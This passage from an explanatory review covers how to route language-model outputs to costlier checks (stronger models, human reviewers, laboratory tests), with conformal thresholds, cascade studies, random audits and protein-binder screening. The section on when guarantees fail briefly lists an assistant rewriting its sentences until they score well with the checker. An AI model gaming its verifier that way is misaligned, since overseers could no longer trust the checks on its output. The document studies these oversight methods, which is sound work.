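3. Use the score in position k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. Flag every new citation that scores at or below the threshold.

With 25 unsupported citations and a target of 90%, k is 26 × 0.9 = 23.4, which rounds up to 24. A new unsupported citation is equally likely to score below all 25, above all 25, or in any of the 24 gaps between them, which makes 26 possible places. In 24 of these it falls below the threshold, so the method has a 24/26, or 92.3%, chance of flagging it. Goo and colleagues measured 92.2% over 1,000 random splits of their data. An ordinary threshold, set to flag 90% of the sample, flagged only 84.8% of new unsupported citations. With 200 in the sample, the two methods performed almost the same.

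High targets need many labelled errors, and when errors are rare, finding enough of them means labelling many outputs. The position k can't be greater than n, the number of labelled errors, so a 90% target needs at least 9 errors and a 99% target needs at least 99.

The guarantee fixes the catch rate but doesn't improve the checker, so a poor checker has to flag more good citations to reach that rate.

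Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method to losses that aren't all or nothing, such as the share of an answer's wrong sentences that the checker misses. The operator chooses the threshold that flags the least while satisfying:

n/(n + 1) × (average loss in the sample) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

B is the largest possible loss on one item. The second term treats the next item as if it will have that loss, which protects against a lucky sample. Each unsupported citation that passes has a loss of 1. One miss among 25 gives (1 + 1)/26 = 7.7%, within the 10% limit, but two misses give 11.5%. The threshold therefore has to flag 24 of the 25, as before.

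This method requires that flagging more outputs never increases the loss on any item. Selective risk doesn't meet that condition because it can rise when the system accepts fewer outputs, as in the earlier example with ten sentences. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without the condition, the average loss can be almost as bad as possible, whatever the target. An operator can avoid this problem by limiting accepted errors as a share of all outputs, because that share never increases as the system flags more. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) provides guarantees for more general losses.

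### An average guarantee or a confident one

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the conformal guarantee averages over both the new output and the draw of the labelled sample. An operator usually draws only one sample, so the resulting threshold can fall short of the target. With 25 labelled errors and a 90% target, the threshold has a 27% chance of catching fewer than 90% of errors in the long run.

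*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) offers a stronger guarantee, which applies to selective risk. Language models judged which of two texts people would prefer, and a verdict counted as wrong if it differed from the human label. The operator chooses a maximum error rate among accepted verdicts, and the method keeps the rate at or below that limit in at least 90% of possible samples.

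The procedure starts with a very strict threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step, it counts the errors among the accepted items in the labelled sample and computes an upper confidence limit on the true error rate. When the limit exceeds the target, it stops and keeps the previous threshold. Suppose the target is 10%. If 12 of 200 accepted items are wrong, the observed rate is 6% and the upper limit is about 9%, so the procedure continues. If the next threshold accepts 250 items with 20 errors, the observed rate is 8% but the limit is about 11%, so the procedure returns to the stricter threshold.

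When many thresholds are tested, one may pass by luck. Testing them in order limits this risk, because the procedure can fail only if it passes the first threshold whose true error rate is too high, and the chance of that is at most 10%.

The researchers tested it with 500 labelled items, repeating each experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data. The target was 90% agreement with people on summaries and 85% on chatbot answers. The table shows the share of items accepted and, in brackets, how often the method met the target on new data:

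| How the threshold was chosen | Summaries | Chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|
| Taking confidence at face value | 90% (42%) | 95% (0.1%) |
| Lowest threshold that met the target in the sample | 58% (48%) | 61% (54%) |
| With an upper confidence limit | 56% (91%) | 63% (91%) |

The guarantee seems to reduce coverage very little, though the comparison is imperfect because the last row comes from a chain of three judges and the other two come from GPT-4 Turbo alone.

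### When the guarantee stops holding

These guarantees depend on the new outputs resembling the labelled sample. The conformal methods require exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the labelled and new items together is equally likely. Jung and colleagues assume that the labelled items are a random sample from the same population as the new ones. Either condition can fail if the generator or the checker changes, visitors start asking about other topics, the assistant rewrites its sentences until they score well, or the labelled sentences come from only a few answers.

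Goo and colleagues showed that such a guarantee can fail badly. The unsupported citations they used for calibration were artificial, made by pairing claims with the wrong passages from the same paper. These were easy to spot, with an average score of 0.20. The researchers then tested 71 harder cases from another dataset, in which the passage was on the right topic but contradicted the claim. These averaged 0.50. The threshold that caught 90% of the easy cases caught only 37% of the hard ones.

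Raising the threshold from 0.42 to 0.83 brought the catch rate on the hard cases back to 90%. But the higher threshold also flagged about 46% of the citations from real systems, compared with 3–6% at the lower one. The hard cases were deliberately difficult, so Goo and colleagues expect real errors to fall somewhere between them and the easier cases, but an operator who calibrates on invented errors can't know where in that range they fall.

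They rightly advise recalibrating on citations from the system in use, but they tell users to label at least 200 *flagged* citations. Recalibrating on flagged citations alone can never raise the threshold.

A guarantee can hold even when the data changes after calibration. Jung and colleagues calibrated their judges on answers from one set of chatbots and tested them on answers from another. The method still met its targets more than 90% of the time, with a small loss of coverage, perhaps because the kind of question stayed the same.

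### Separate data for the threshold and the result

The middle row of Jung and colleagues' table shows why an operator shouldn't report results on the data used to choose the threshold. The method in that row always picked a threshold that met the target on its own sample, but those thresholds met the target on new data about half the time. The lowest threshold that meets a target on one sample often does so partly by chance, so it may miss the target on new data.

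The same problem affects any choice made by looking at results. Goo and colleagues compared two prompts for their checker on 208 labelled pairs. One had a Cohen's kappa of 0.46 and the other 0.33. On 802 new pairs, the order reversed, with 0.38 for the first and 0.57 for the second. (They had chosen the first because it rejected fewer genuine citations, and that advantage did hold up.)

An operator needs three sets of labelled outputs: one to train the checker or a learned escalation rule, one to choose the threshold, and one to report the result. Conformal methods need this separation too. If the checker has trained on the errors in the calibration set, it will probably score them lower than new errors, and the threshold will be too low. Reusing data may do little harm when the sample is large and there are few settings to choose, as in Liu and colleagues' chain of judges, but the operator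 can find that out only by testing on fresh data.

### Random audits

Even a properly chosen and tested threshold can go out of date. The office can check for this by having staff read a random sample of the sentences it would otherwise accept. Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm does this kind of sampling automatically.

Suppose the checker performs as in the first example, so that the office accepts 8,000 of every 10,000 sentences the assistant writes, and 3.75% of those accepted are wrong. If staff audit one accepted sentence in twenty, they read 400 and should find about 15 errors. They should find about 30 if the error rate among accepted sentences doubles. If the office investigates whenever 400 audited sentences contain 23 or more errors, it will have a false alarm about 3% of the time and detect the doubling about 92% of the time.

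Auditing this way is slow and fairly expensive. The audits cost $400, about a third of the $1,160 that flagging saves on 10,000 sentences at the earlier prices. A smaller audit costs less but takes longer to reveal a problem. If staff audited one sentence in a hundred, they would expect to find 3 errors in the same period, or 6 if the error rate had doubled, and couldn't reliably tell the two apart.

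The office can track other figures without any extra checking, such as the number of sentences flagged and the share of those that turn out to be wrong. A sudden change in either is a good reason to investigate, but these figures can also be falsely reassuring. If the assistant's errors become harder to spot, as the harder citations were, more of them score above the threshold and staff find fewer errors among the flagged sentences. Without an audit of the accepted sentences, the assistant would seem to have improved.

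## How much accuracy has routing bought, and at what cost?

The most complete evidence on the benefits of routing comes from do Rosario and Atef, who work at CustomGPT.ai, a company whose product includes claim verification. They used 495 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a source document. The decision model Jev judged every claim, and GPT-6 Astra's verdict replaced Jev's wherever Jev's confidence in its verdict fell below a threshold. Both models had judged all the claims beforehand, so they could simulate any routing rule from the stored verdicts.

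The claims came from 11 datasets, 45 from each. Accuracy in the table is balanced accuracy, computed within each dataset and then averaged across the 11. Perfect routing escalates exactly the claims Jev gets wrong, which would require knowing the right answers.

| | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims approved | Claims escalated | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 73.27% | 23.23% | none | $0.05 |
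| Random escalation | 73.36% | about 20.4% (expected) | 30.9% | $2.81 |
| Escalation by confidence | 74.10% | 19.22% | 29.9% | $2.92 |
| Astra alone | 73.83% | 14.14% | all | $8.93 |
| Perfect routing | 82.91% | 12.12% | 20.2% | $1.60 |

Routing by confidence cost two-thirds less than using Astra alone. The accuracy difference of 0.27 points is far too small to distinguish from zero with this sample (95% interval −3.85 to 4.15). Escalating a similar share of claims at random cost slightly less than routing by confidence and scored only 0.74 points lower, which is also within the noise. The saving therefore came from sending Astra fewer claims, and the choice of claims hardly mattered.

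The researchers also compared the two methods at six matched escalation rates, from 11% to 65%. Confidence did better each time, by 0.65 to 2.51 points. This evidence is weaker than it seems because all six comparisons use the same claims, which the researchers also used to set the thresholds. If the noise is similar to that in the comparison with Astra, settling a difference of 0.65 points would take roughly 19,000 claims.

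### Why the score added so little

Jev and Astra are about equally accurate on this task. Jev got 100 of the 495 claims wrong. Astra was right on only 34 of those, and it was wrong on 41 that Jev had right. Sending 150 random claims to Astra would correct about 10 verdicts and introduce about 12 new errors. Perfect routing does so much better because it makes all 34 corrections and introduces no errors. It still leaves the 66 claims that both models get wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only about 22 claims.

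To get more of those repairs, an operator needs a score that identifies Jev's mistakes. Jev's confidence separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.722, compared with 0.868 when its probabilities were used to separate supported claims from unsupported ones.

These two numbers can be far apart. Suppose a checker is right about 80% of supported claims and 80% of unsupported ones, and always gives its verdict a probability of 0.95. Its AUROC is 0.80 for separating supported from unsupported claims, because its verdicts are usually right, but only 0.5 for finding its own mistakes, because every verdict has the same confidence. Jev's verdicts without their probabilities would separate the claims with an AUROC of 0.79. Most of the 0.868 therefore reflects how often Jev is right, which doesn't help to decide which verdicts to escalate.

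Jev also made some mistakes with near-certainty. It gave one group of about 50 claims an average 5% chance of being supported, but 29% were supported. Its confidence in those verdicts was about 0.95, so most thresholds would accept them. Ten of its 100 mistakes had a reported probability of exactly 0 or 1, and a threshold could catch those only by escalating everything.

### What the extra money bought

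Comparing the routed system only with Astra alone favors routing, because an operator could also use Jev alone. Routing cost 61 times as much as Jev alone and scored 0.83 points higher (95% interval −3.36 to 4.86). Two runs of Jev on the same claims differed by about the same amount.

Routing reduced the number of unsupported claims the system approved. Out of 1,000 claims in this mix, 400 are unsupported. Jev approves about 93 of them, the routed system 77 and Astra 57. Routing therefore prevents 16 wrong approvals for $2.87, or about 18 cents each. Sending everything to Astra prevents another 20, at about 30 cents each. If a wrong approval costs more than 30 cents, Astra alone looks like the better choice, but it also rejects more supported claims, about 160 of the 600 compared with 109 for Jev.

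Escalating claims by confidence lowered the rate of wrong approvals from 23.2% to 19.2%. Escalating the same share at random would be expected to lower it to about 20.4%, so most of the reduction doesn't depend on the confidence score. The difference between the two methods is two or three claims out of 198. Like the study of chained decision models, this one doesn't compare routing with adjusting the cheap judge's own threshold.

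### Tuning and testing on the same claims

When do Rosario and Atef picked the threshold that did best on all 495 claims and scored it on the same claims, routing reached 75.82% accuracy at $1.62. The figures in the table, 74.10% at $2.92, come from a fairer test in which they repeatedly split the claims into five parts, chose the threshold on four and scored it on the fifth. The 1.72-point drop is about six times the routed system's apparent lead over Astra. The paper corrects the 75.82% result, which do Rosario had published in an earlier article.

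The best threshold also depended heavily on which claims were in the sample. In 1,000 rounds of this procedure, a threshold that escalates 17.2% of the claims was best 669 times, and one that escalates 64.8% was best 253 times. The average escalation rate of 29.9% therefore doesn't correspond to any threshold that an operator would set.

Tuning mattered far less in a larger study, *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026), which used 2,100 decisions. Testing the thresholds on separate data changed the study's measure of agreement by no more than 0.002.

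### When the larger model is better

Burleigh, of the online education provider Khan Academy, studied conversations in which students explain their mathematics to a chatbot. A small model decided whether the student had met a criterion, then gave a confidence score from 0 to 100. Low-confidence decisions went to a larger model from the same developer. Three experts had labelled every decision, and the table shows agreement with their majority as Cohen's kappa. The last column gives the share of the difference in kappa between the small and large models that routing recovered.

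| Small and large model | Error AUROC | Kappa: small, routed, large | Cost per 1,000: small, routed, large | Escalated | Difference recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 | 0.857 | 0.783, 0.802, 0.819 | $1.64, $2.27, $9.49 | 7% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, GPT-5.4 | 0.757 | 0.677, 0.763, 0.770 | $0.30, $3.54, $6.88 | 47% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Pro | 0.678 | 0.740, 0.783, 0.810 | $0.39, $1.09, $5.59 | 13% | 61% |

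Burleigh ran no random control, but escalating 7% of decisions at random would recover about 7% of the gap between the two models in a pair. All three pairs did much better than that, although the Claude result is uncertain because its two models were so close. The 95% interval for the routed system's difference from Opus runs from a loss of 0.039, which would mean that routing recovered nothing, to a gain of 0.005.

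Burleigh counts the Gemini pair as a failure because no threshold brought it within 0.02 of the larger model's kappa. That seems too harsh, because Flash-Lite's stated confidence was a good guide to which decisions to escalate within the few thresholds available. It took only three different values, so the strictest threshold escalated 13% of decisions, and the only way to escalate more was to send everything.

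The larger models also did worse on the escalated decisions, with a kappa between 0.47 and 0.67, compared with 0.77 to 0.82 overall. Some of the decisions had no clear right answer, and a better model can't do much about cases that experts dispute. All three small models were less confident where the experts had split two to one, and Haiku's AUROC fell from 0.876 to 0.620 on those decisions.

Choosing a different small model could matter more than routing. Haiku alone had a slightly higher kappa than GPT-5.4 alone at a quarter of the cost, and a higher kappa than the routed GPT pair at less than half the cost. The routed Gemini pair matched Haiku's kappa for about a third less money.

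Routing also saved time, which matters because a student is waiting for the next question. With the Claude pair, the median decision took 2.1 seconds instead of 5.3. The slowest 5% of decisions still took more than 8 seconds, because an escalated decision has to wait for both models.

### A small model, a large model and a person

In *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025) built a three-stage chain. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters answers first, one with 8 billion can answer again, and a person can take over if the system's confidence is still low.

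They measured how much accuracy routing between the two models gained per unit of extra cost, and compared it with a straight line from the small model to the large one. Choosing between the models at random would give results on that line, so it serves as a control at equal cost. Suppose the small model is right 40% of the time at a cost of 1, and the large one 80% of the time at a cost of 9. The line then gains 5 points of accuracy for each extra unit of cost, and a result of +100% would mean gaining 10 points.

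The score was the probability of "yes" when a model judged whether the small model's answer was correct:

| Model that gave the score | Easy school science | Harder school science | US medical exam | Indian medical exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The small model itself | −4% | −5% | −14% | −5% |
| The large model | +118% | +38% | +6% or −7% | −4% |

The paper gives two different values for the large model on the US exam. The standard errors are between 9 and 17 points, so the two gains on school science are clear, but the other results are compatible with no gain. When the small model judged its own answers, routing did no better than a random mix on any of the four sets. Using the large model as the checker can still save money, because judging an answer takes one token, while writing a new one takes a full chain of reasoning.

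A similar pair of Qwen models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. When the small model had 3 billion parameters, the Llama results were too noisy to interpret, which is unsurprising because the gap between the models was smaller and left less for routing to recover.

The third stage simulated a person who always gave the right answer. Over 1,000 questions, the full chain had a lower combined penalty for errors, computing and handovers than either model alone on three of the four sets, but no clear advantage on the US medical exam. The stated penalty for a handover to the person was a tenth of the penalty for an error. However, the formula used to set the thresholds appears to add the full error penalty to each handover, because it counts every question without a correct machine answer as wrong. The simulation is therefore poor evidence about when to call a person.

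### Sending doubtful verdicts to people

*VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026), from the job site Indeed, looks for doubtful verdicts from a language-model judge that compares generated text with résumés and job postings. The judge lists the claims in the text, checks each against the document and then gives an overall verdict. VERDI uses this written reasoning to measure how many steps agree with the final verdict, how one-sided the individual findings are, and how many of the judge's quotations occur in the document. A small logistic regression combines these measures with simpler features, such as length and the number of hedging words, without calling the judge again.

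With GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, the system flagged 17–23% of verdicts for review and caught 71–88% of the errors. The last two columns follow from the published rates, and the final one assumes that reviewers make no mistakes:

| What the judge checked | Verdicts flagged | Errors caught | Flagged verdicts that were wrong | Accuracy before and after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims about the candidate | 17.6% | 71.1% | 69% | 83% → 95% |
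| Details such as dates and quantities | 22.9% | 87.7% | 62% | 84% → 98% |
| Relevance of the skills mentioned | 22.2% | 79.3% | 42% | 88% → 98% |

These catch rates are about four times those of random review, though they may be somewhat optimistic. Qi and colleagues don't say that they chose the thresholds on separate data, and the first row is hard to reconcile with the AUROC of 0.726 they report. Catching 71% of errors while flagging under 7% of correct verdicts implies an AUROC of about 0.82, even if the order within the flagged and accepted groups is random. Either the missed errors had higher confidence than most correct verdicts, or the routing figures come from a model that had already seen the data.

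The method also transferred poorly. A version trained on Indeed's data had an AUROC of 0.855 on that data, but 0.517 on news summaries and 0.631 on short factual claims checked against Wikipedia. A version trained on the Wikipedia claims transferred better, with an AUROC of 0.761 on Indeed's data and 0.623 on the summaries.

VERDI relies on the judge contradicting itself, but many errors contain no contradiction. In 59% of the judge's errors on the Wikipedia claims, at least four-fifths of the reasoning steps agreed with the wrong verdict.

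Content moderation gives a less favourable result once the double counting in Bachar and colleagues' cost formula is corrected. They tested their small classifier on text as well as videos, and the error affects both sets of results. Besides token probabilities and stated confidence, the classifier used two special answers that let the model report missing evidence or an unclear policy.

For GPT-4o-mini's labels on text, the best score based on token probabilities flagged 331 items for review, while the classifier flagged 148, or 16% of the total. The paper doesn't give catch rates, but its costs imply that the classifier caught about 95 of the 135 errors, or roughly 70%, compared with the 16% that random review would catch. The published cost is $38, against $127 for reviewing nothing, but the $38 figure counts each saving twice. Counting each saving once raises the cost to about $127, which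 means the reviews saved about as much as they cost. For the other six models tested on text, the corrected cost is between about $130 and $170.

The reviews gained so little because about 64% of the classifier's flags were right, which is the break-even rate at this study's prices. The double counting makes that rate appear to be 32%, which tends to make the system flag too much. A stricter threshold chosen with the corrected formula might well save money.

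### Where routing paid

The table puts the cases side by side. "Missing" means that the study doesn't state the figure.

| Case | Escalated | Errors caught | Accuracy, without and with routing | Cost | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do Rosario and Atef: claims, Jev to Astra | 30% | missing | 73.3% → 74.1% (balanced) | $2.92 per 1,000; Astra alone $8.93 | yes, no clear difference |
| Burleigh: student answers, Claude | 7% | missing | kappa 0.783 → 0.802 | $2.27 per 1,000; Opus alone $9.49 | missing |
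| Burleigh: student answers, GPT | 47% | missing | kappa 0.677 → 0.763 | $3.54 per 1,000; GPT-5.4 alone $6.88 | missing |
| Burleigh: student answers, Gemini | 13% | missing | kappa 0.740 → 0.783 | $1.09 per 1,000; Pro alone $5.59 | missing |
| Fanconi and van der Schaar: exam questions | missing | missing | charts only | charts only | in effect; gains on school science, none on medicine |
| Qi and colleagues: judge's verdicts, to a person | 18–23% | 71–88% | missing after review | missing | missing |
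| Bachar and colleagues: text moderation, GPT-4o-mini | 16% | missing (about 70% implied) | missing after review | published $38, corrected about $127; no review $127 | missing |

Error AUROC alone doesn't distinguish the cases where routing worked from those where it didn't. Gemini Flash-Lite had the lowest AUROC in Burleigh's study, 0.678, and routing still recovered most of the difference between the two Gemini models. Jev's AUROC was higher, at 0.722, but routing produced no measurable gain. The larger Gemini model was clearly better than the smaller one, whereas Astra was no more accurate than Jev overall. Before paying for a second model's verdicts, an operator should count how many of the first model's errors it corrects and how many correct answers it changes to wrong ones.

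A second model with lower overall accuracy can still help if it is better on the doubtful cases, as in the chain of decision models that beat random escalation by two to four points. But even a good second model helps little if the score doesn't identify the errors that model would fix. This may have happened on the medical exams, and on the hardest MATH problems, where accuracy rose barely faster than it would have with random checks.

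Whether closer verification is worthwhile also depends on its price. At Indeed, 42% of the flagged verdicts about skills were wrong. At that error rate, verification would more than pay for itself at the Sydney office, which breaks even at 22%, but would lose money at the moderation study's prices.

Only two of the five studies compared routing with random escalation or a similar baseline, though the comparison takes almost no extra work if both models have already answered a labelled sample. The expected accuracy of random escalation is the average of the two models' accuracies, weighted by the share of outputs each one decides. If a small model that is right 80% of the time passes a random 30% of its cases to a model that is right 90% of the time, the expected accuracy is 83%. A routed system that reaches 84% is four points better than the small model alone, but only one of those points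 comes from the confidence score.

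## What changes when the costlier check is a person or a laboratory experiment?

Several of the simulations described so far assumed a reviewer who never makes mistakes. Real reviewers miss errors, introduce errors into correct outputs, and are influenced by what the system shows them. Laboratory experiments raise a different problem, because in protein design most outputs fail, which reverses the usual routing rule.

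### What to tell a reviewer

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested what people should see when a model escalates an item to them. The items were pictures from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti, most of which contain no animal. A model labelled each picture "animal" or "no animal" and escalated those with scores in an uncertain middle range. The researchers showed 80 escalated pictures, half of which the model had labelled correctly, to 198 people recruited online. Each person labelled 20 pictures under each of four conditions. The last two figures follow from averages that the paper reports:

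| What people saw with the picture | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the model | 58.4% |
| That the model had escalated it | 61.9% |
| The model's label | about 56.5% |
| Both | about 59% |

People were most accurate when they were told that the model was unsure but weren't shown its label. Bondi and colleagues suggest that being told this made people concentrate harder, though the experiment didn't measure concentration. Showing the label did more harm than good. Seeing only the label lowered people's accuracy by 8.7 points on pictures the model had got wrong, to 41.9%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. It raised accuracy by only 5.1 points on pictures the model had got right, because people tended to choose the same label without seeing it.

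The model and the people also tended to get the same pictures wrong. Without seeing the label, people were right on 66% of the pictures the model got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong. In the full test set, the model was right on 58% of the pictures it escalated, and at the experiment's rates a reviewer would be right on only about 60% of them. By the earlier rule for an imperfect check, even free reviews would help only where more than 40% of the labels are wrong, and here 42% were. Individual volunteers had been 96% accurate on a general set of pictures, so a planner who relied on that figure would have expected far more from the reviews.

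The reviews at least take little time. A person would review about 1,000 of 109,000 pictures a month, which Bondi and colleagues estimate would take 3 hours, compared with 302 hours for reviewing them all. But the 302 hours is based on ten seconds per picture, and they estimate that an easy picture takes one second. If the easy pictures took one second each, reviewing them all would take about 33 hours.

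Bondi and colleagues don't expect the exact pattern to hold for other tasks. Two conservation experts who took the same survey also did better when they knew the model had escalated a picture, but their results differed in other ways. The tourist office would have to test its own review screen.

### Making rejection as easy as acceptance

People who check a language model's text accept many of its errors. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, had students on a university data science course write a short proposal, then gave each student eight suggested revisions from GPT-4.1. Four were sound and four deliberately flawed, with faults such as invented references or an irrelevant source of data. One group simply accepted or rejected each suggestion, while another also had to write a reason for every decision. The comparison covered 129 students:

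| | Flawed suggestions accepted | Sound suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 65% | 81% |
| Decision with a written reason | 41% | 86% |

The students who did not write reasons caught about a third of the errors and rejected a fifth of the good suggestions. Writing reasons improved both figures, even though many of the reasons were superficial. Nobody had told the students to look for flaws, and half the suggestions had one, so trained staff may do better. Writing reasons also takes time, which raises the cost of every check.

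Reviewers can miss more errors when rejecting an output takes more work than accepting it. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked emissions figures taken from company reports and presented as AI suggestions. Participants accepted more wrong figures when they had to correct any figure they marked as wrong. Bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect. Participants' attitudes to AI, measured at least a week earlier, predicted performance better than age or other demographic characteristics did, and those sceptical of AI found more errors.

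The two results are compatible because Tao and colleagues made both decisions more laborious, whereas in Beck and colleagues' experiment only rejection took extra work. A review screen that lets staff accept a sentence with one click but makes them type a new one to reject it will probably let more errors through. The office could ask staff only to mark bad sentences and leave the rewriting for later.

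### More flags than time

Suppose the checker flags 120 sentences a day and staff have time to read 100. The backlog grows by 20 a day and reaches 400 after 20 working days. If staff read the oldest first, a newly flagged sentence then waits four days, by which time the visitor has probably gone home.

Staff who have time to read only 100 of 120 sentences at their normal pace could instead hurry and read them all. Suppose 42 of the 120 are wrong, and 39 of those are among the 100 with the lowest classifier scores. If staff repair 90% of the errors they see at their normal pace, they would fix about 35 by reading those 100. By hurrying through all 120, they would fix more only if their repair rate stayed above 84%. If they read the first 100 to arrive at their normal pace, regardless of score, they would fix 31 or 32.

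If staff can check 100 sentences a day, setting the threshold to flag 100 on an average day isn't quite enough, because they can't carry spare time over from a quiet day to a busy one. If 80 sentences are flagged on Monday and 120 on Tuesday, 20 are still unchecked on Tuesday evening. The office needs some spare capacity and a rule for handling unchecked sentences. If it releases them unread, it should count them as accepted when it calculates the error rate that visitors see.

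### Choosing a reviewer

It seems natural to choose the reviewer who knows the subject best. Bui and Mai (2026), in *Who Should Verify?*, show how badly this can go. Two language models each answered 803 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly on their own. Both then reviewed answers drafted by a third model, Haiku-5-5, which had 786 right and 214 wrong:

| Reviewer | Right when working alone | Errors fixed | Right answers spoiled | Right after review |
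|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku-4-5 | 803 | 98 | 122 | 762 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 803 | 93 | 66 | 813 |

The reviewers fixed nearly the same number of errors, but Haiku-4-5 changed almost twice as many right answers to wrong ones and finished 51 behind. The drafts would have been better without its review.

A confidence score might still make Haiku-4-5 useful. It fixed 46% of the wrong drafts and spoiled 16% of the right ones. If those rates held on the drafts that the score flagged, Haiku-4-5 would do more good than harm wherever more than 25% of them were wrong. The threshold for GPT-5.4-mini is 16%. Across all drafts, 21% were wrong, which is above the threshold for GPT-5.4-mini but below the one for Haiku-4-5. But the rates may well be worse on flagged drafts, since people in the Serengeti experiment did worst on the pictures that the model got wrong.

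Bui and Mai repeated the exercise with each of four models writing the drafts. Choosing a reviewer by its results after reading the drafts gave an average accuracy of 79.7%, against 76.8% when choosing by solo scores, a gain of 2.9 points (95% interval 1.5 to 4.4). For two of the four drafting models, the first method chose no review. The question set favours disagreement between models, which probably enlarges the effect. In a second test, one small model checked short numerical reports under three prompts, and the two ways of choosing gave the same accuracy.

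Comparing reviewers doesn't require labeling every question, because a question on which all the final answers agree can't change their ranking. Bui and Mai's procedure needed an average of 223 labels out of 700 to find an option within one percentage point of the best. Such a comparison doesn't show whether the best option is good enough. In a study of 48 reports on Singapore's electricity demand, two ways of choosing the published figure differed on only five reports, and checking those five showed that the methods were tied. Checking all 48 showed that each method was right on only eight.

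The same test would suit human reviewers, although Bui and Mai tried it only on models. The tourist office could give each candidate a set of flagged sentences from the assistant, on the screen that staff would use, then count the errors the candidate fixes and the correct sentences the candidate spoils. A quiz on Sydney's history would not measure how well candidates correct the assistant's sentences. Leaving the sentences as they are should be one of the options.

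### Confidence scores for designed proteins

In protein design, the generator proposes the amino-acid sequence of a binder, a small protein meant to attach to a target protein. The checker is a structure predictor such as AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of the binder, both alone and joined to its target. For the costlier check, a laboratory makes the protein and measures whether it binds.

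A design can fail because the protein doesn't fold into the intended shape, or because it folds correctly but doesn't attach to the target. Designers use several of the predictor's confidence measures to screen for these failures:

- pLDDT rates confidence in the local shape of the protein, and helps to detect designs that won't fold.
- Predicted aligned error (pAE) estimates how far out of place one amino acid is relative to another, in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). The average over pairs with one member in each protein, called pAE interaction or ipAE, should be low.
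- ipTM rates confidence in the position of the two proteins relative to each other, from 0 to 1.
- ipSAE also runs from 0 to 1, but uses only the pairs with a low predicted error.

The last measure avoids a weakness of averages. Suppose the expected error is 5 ångströms for 80% of the pairs and 30 ångströms for the other 20%, which are in a floppy tail that plays no part in binding. The average is 10 ångströms, a common cut-off, so the tail alone could disqualify a good design.

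All four measures score confidence in a predicted structure. A designer who filters by them assumes that a binder is more likely to work if its predicted fit to the target has a high confidence score.

### How much filtering helps

Bennett, Coventry and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning*. For each target, they made about 15,000 designs chosen by an older physics-based filter and about 5,000 chosen by an AlphaFold filter, which required a pAE interaction below 10. The success rate with the AlphaFold filter was 8 times higher on one target and 30 times higher on another. On two other targets, only the AlphaFold set contained binders. Neither set contained binders for a second site on one of the targets.

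These ratios are rough, because each successful campaign found between 1 and 17 binders among about 20,000 designs. Even with the filter, fewer than 1% of designs worked. The checker also needed a fair amount of computing time. It took about 30 seconds per design on a graphics processor and passed only 2.3% of designs, so finding 5,000 that passed would take about 1,800 processor-hours.

In *Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design*, Overath and colleagues (2025) compared the measures on more targets. They collected results for 3,766 designed binders tested against 15 targets and predicted all the structures again in the same way. They compared scores by average precision, which is calculated by finding, for each design that bound, the share of designs ranked at or above it that bound, and then averaging those shares. If two of five designs bind and they rank first and fourth,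 the average precision is (1/1 + 2/4)/2, or 0.75. A random ranking would score about the same as the overall success rate. ipSAE from AlphaFold 3 had an average precision 1.4 times that of ipAE, though performance varied by target.

Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, reanalysed 3,532 of those designs, 391 of which had bound. AlphaFold 3's ipSAE had an average precision of 0.55 within targets, and a combination of three newer predictors reached 0.66 (95% interval for the difference 0.02 to 0.26). In the same study, two Claude models ran whole design campaigns and ranked 30 designs for each target, mostly by the combined score. Anthropic, Shanehsazzadeh's employer, develops those models, but two outside laboratories made the measurements without knowing how any design had ranked. Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound. Across the 41 main rankings, the success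 rate was:

| Designs tested from each ranking | Share that bound |
|---|---|
| Top one | 49% |
| Top five | 44% |
| Top ten | 39% |
| All 30 | 28% |

The gain is smaller than in the study by Bennett and colleagues, partly because these 30 designs had already passed a filter based on the same predictors. A combination of seven predictors not used in the selection had a slightly higher average precision on the tested designs, 0.57 compared with 0.52.

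The scores were much less useful for deciding which targets to attempt. None of the designs bound one target and only 3 of 90 bound another, yet the median scores for both were around 0.7, only just below the median for a target that 54 of 90 bound. Failures were clustered by target. If each of the top five designs had an independent 44% chance of binding, about 39 of the 41 rankings would have a binder among the top five, but only 27 did. A laboratory that needs a binder for a particular target can't count on getting one from five promising designs.

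Laboratory results have some error too. The two laboratories' raw results agreed on 89% of the designs both measured. Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProtDBench* that scores reported by different studies are hard to compare because the studies use different tests and prediction settings.

### Why the high scores get the test

The tourist office sends its lowest-scoring sentences to staff because visitors receive any sentence that isn't checked, and a check changes the result only if the sentence is wrong. A protein laboratory tests its highest-scoring designs instead, since it doesn't use untested designs and a test changes the result only if the design works.

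The earlier rule for accepting, rejecting or checking an output applies whether the check is a person or a laboratory experiment. Suppose relying on a binder that doesn't work would cost a laboratory as much as 1,000 tests, because months of work would depend on it, and discarding a working binder would cost as much as 20. Under the rule, the laboratory discards designs with less than a 1/20, or 5%, chance of working, accepts those above 99.9% without testing, and tests the rest. No current score justifies 99.9% confidence, so the laboratory tests every design it doesn't discard.

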